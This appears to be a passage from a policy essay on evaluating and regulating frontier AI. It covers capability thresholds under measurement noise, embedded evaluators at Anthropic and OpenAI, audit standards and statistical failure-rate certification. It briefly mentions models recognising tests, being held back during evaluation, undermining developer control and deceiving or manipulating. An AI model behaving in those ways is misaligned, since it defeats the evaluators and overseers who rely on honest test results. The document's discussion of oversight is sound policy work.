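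Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to audits of AI companies. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. For example, if an auditor found a model safe on the assumption that it had no internet access, the finding would lapse when the company connected the model to the internet.

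### When a score falls close to the threshold

Suppose a law covers models above 150 on a capability index, and a model scores 148 with a 90% range of 145 to 151. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the score, so one standard deviation is about 1.8 points. The threshold is 2 points, or 1.1 standard deviations, above the score, so the chance that the model's true score is above 150 is about 14%.

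Whether to cover it depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that every model above 150 is dangerous, that missing a dangerous model costs 10, and that covering a harmless one costs 1. The expected costs are:

- leaving the model out: 0.14 × 10 = 1.4
- covering it: 0.86 × 1 = 0.86

The regulator should cover the model, even though its score is below the threshold. Here, missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as covering a safe one, so covering a model is better whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If missing a dangerous model were only five times as bad, the cut-off would rise to 1 in 6, or about 17%, and the regulator should not cover this model. No test can determine this ratio, so the legislature should choose it openly.

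For a model with this much uncertainty, the rule's effective threshold is about 147.6. If the 90% range were twice as wide, from 142 to 154, the effective threshold would fall to about 145. A developer with a model near the threshold would therefore have a reason to allow more testing, since a more precise score could free it from the duties. If the rule instead required officials to be 95% sure that a model was above 150, a developer would benefit from poor measurement, because officials could act only at 153 with the narrower range and 156 with the wider one.

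The same calculation also puts a value on further testing. If the law's duties cost $10 million for a harmless model, a test that settled whether the model is dangerous would be worth up to $8.6 million. But the 14% chance of danger accounts only for noise. It could be much higher if the developer may have held the model back in testing, or if the index leaves out the dangerous ability.

### Who runs the tests

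A developer that tests its own model can choose settings that produce a convenient score. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret, but if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may record the questions. The regulator would need a secure testing arrangement or its own copy of the model, which someone might steal. The regulator could also replace a fifth of the questions every year and publish the old ones so that outsiders could check them for faults.

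Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI can run secret tests and use classified knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator may not have. They depend less on developers' money, but they depend on ministers, who may want particular results.

Testing the finished model may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious damage while a company uses it internally, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack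 is good evidence for that conclusion.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving this kind of access to METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the assessments but can require redactions.

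METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

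METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A company that expects such a review has less freedom to interpret its threshold in its own favor, though the timing doesn't prove that METR's review influenced Anthropic's decision.

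### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
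| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the systems that monitor models | Its assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Its view of the scope and quality of those tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | What it learns as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

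Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee's warning may therefore never reach the public, though readers would at least know that something was missing.

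Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

### Evaluators assigned by the state

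A company that invites evaluators can stop inviting them. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, so a company could not choose the most lenient ones. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't specify what the evaluators could publish. Newsweek reports that the bill would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Officials could then act on what they learned about a dangerous model even if the law's usual measures had failed to identify it.

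One way to handle secrets is to give different readers different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or a redacted version, and giving company boards and, in some cases, regulators the full text. If California's officials could read what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, they could judge whether the evidence supported the assessment, without helping Anthropic's competitors.

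Readers also need to know how deeply an evaluator looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. An official might accept the first level for a reporting duty but want at least the second before exempting a model near a dangerous threshold.

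Evaluators need supervision too, especially if the company they evaluate pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The new body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. The pool of experts is small. Of the contributors listed on *Trust but Verify*, the study of how to put SB 53 into practice, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

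### Standards now being written

Without a common standard, two honest evaluators could test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but a legislature could require developers to follow such a guide when they report scores.

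European standards can have more legal force. Once the EU has published a reference to a *harmonised standard* in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to go out for public comment. A month later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were late. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, until there is a harmonised standard for them.

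The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, has a much shorter timetable. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors hired by December will have to start work before those standards exist.

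California has also passed auditing laws that the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries want mandatory audits too, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

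### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a standard with a numerical pass mark. They argue that laws demand acceptable risk without defining it, and that benchmarks are too fragile to show that a risk is acceptable. They cite research in which small changes in wording made language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

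Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, ε might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. A statistical procedure then estimates the failure rate within that range and adds a margin for error. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

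To test whether the car recognises a pedestrian, the procedure makes many slightly altered copies of a photograph. For each copy, it records how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to those numbers, transformed if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to cause a mistake. It repeats this for many photographs and averages the results, and the tester doesn't need to see inside the system.

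On small networks where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were less than 1% off. But the method assumes that the confidence scores are normally distributed, and they often aren't when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input. In one such test the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but there is no formal guarantee unless the scores are normally distributed.

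Errors of that size would be far too large for the braking example, in which Levy and Perl set δ at one failure in a billion hours, a figure from aviation. In a normal distribution, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. A test on a few thousand altered photographs can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but it gives almost no evidence about the distribution's shape that far out.

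Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an average, to calculate how many samples are needed. Estimating a rate to within one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million a second. The approach is far more practical for a failure rate of one in a hundred, which needs about 23,000 samples. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a real one.

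The method also assumes that failures happen at random. An attacker searches for an input that works, so a model that fails once in a million random attempts could still be easy to misuse. The certificate would be more useful for assessing a braking system or a medical scanner than for deciding whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon.

Separating the two stages is useful even without the statistics. The authority has to publish the risk it will accept before anyone runs the test, so a company can't change the pass mark after seeing its result. If the test later turns out to be faulty, experts can replace it without changing δ.

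### Are adjustable rules too easy to change?

Companies plan training runs and data centres long in advance, and a rule that officials can change makes those plans riskier. Lobbyists may also find adjustable rules easier to influence. A vote on a statute attracts journalists and campaigners, but few people follow an agency's revision of a test procedure. Small charities may not be able to send anyone to meetings that a large developer's experts can always attend.

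Lobbying can shape statutes too, as the fivefold increase in SB 53's revenue limit suggests. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who traces broad exemptions in the EU's AI Act to industry lobbying. Legislators have to vote again to remove an exemption from a statute.

A fixed number is also less predictable than it looks, because a legislature that can't make small corrections may eventually make a large one. For example, AB 1 would cut California's compute threshold to a tenth of its current value, little more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

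A law can limit how far and how fast officials may change a threshold. Suppose an agency could change a threshold of 10^26 operations once a year, by at most a factor of three, with six months' notice. After two changes, the threshold could be no lower than about 1.1 × 10^25, so a start-up planning a run of 10^25 operations would know that the run would stay below the threshold until at least the third change. The law could also require the agency to publish its evidence and disclose its meetings with companies, which would make lobbying easier to detect.

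Such limits would sometimes make the agency too slow. An annual adjustment could easily miss a jump like the one on SWE-Bench Pro. Emergency powers like those in AB 1 could let the agency act between adjustments, but they would bring back some of the unpredictability. That risk is easier to accept if officials can use the powers only briefly and have to defend each order in court.
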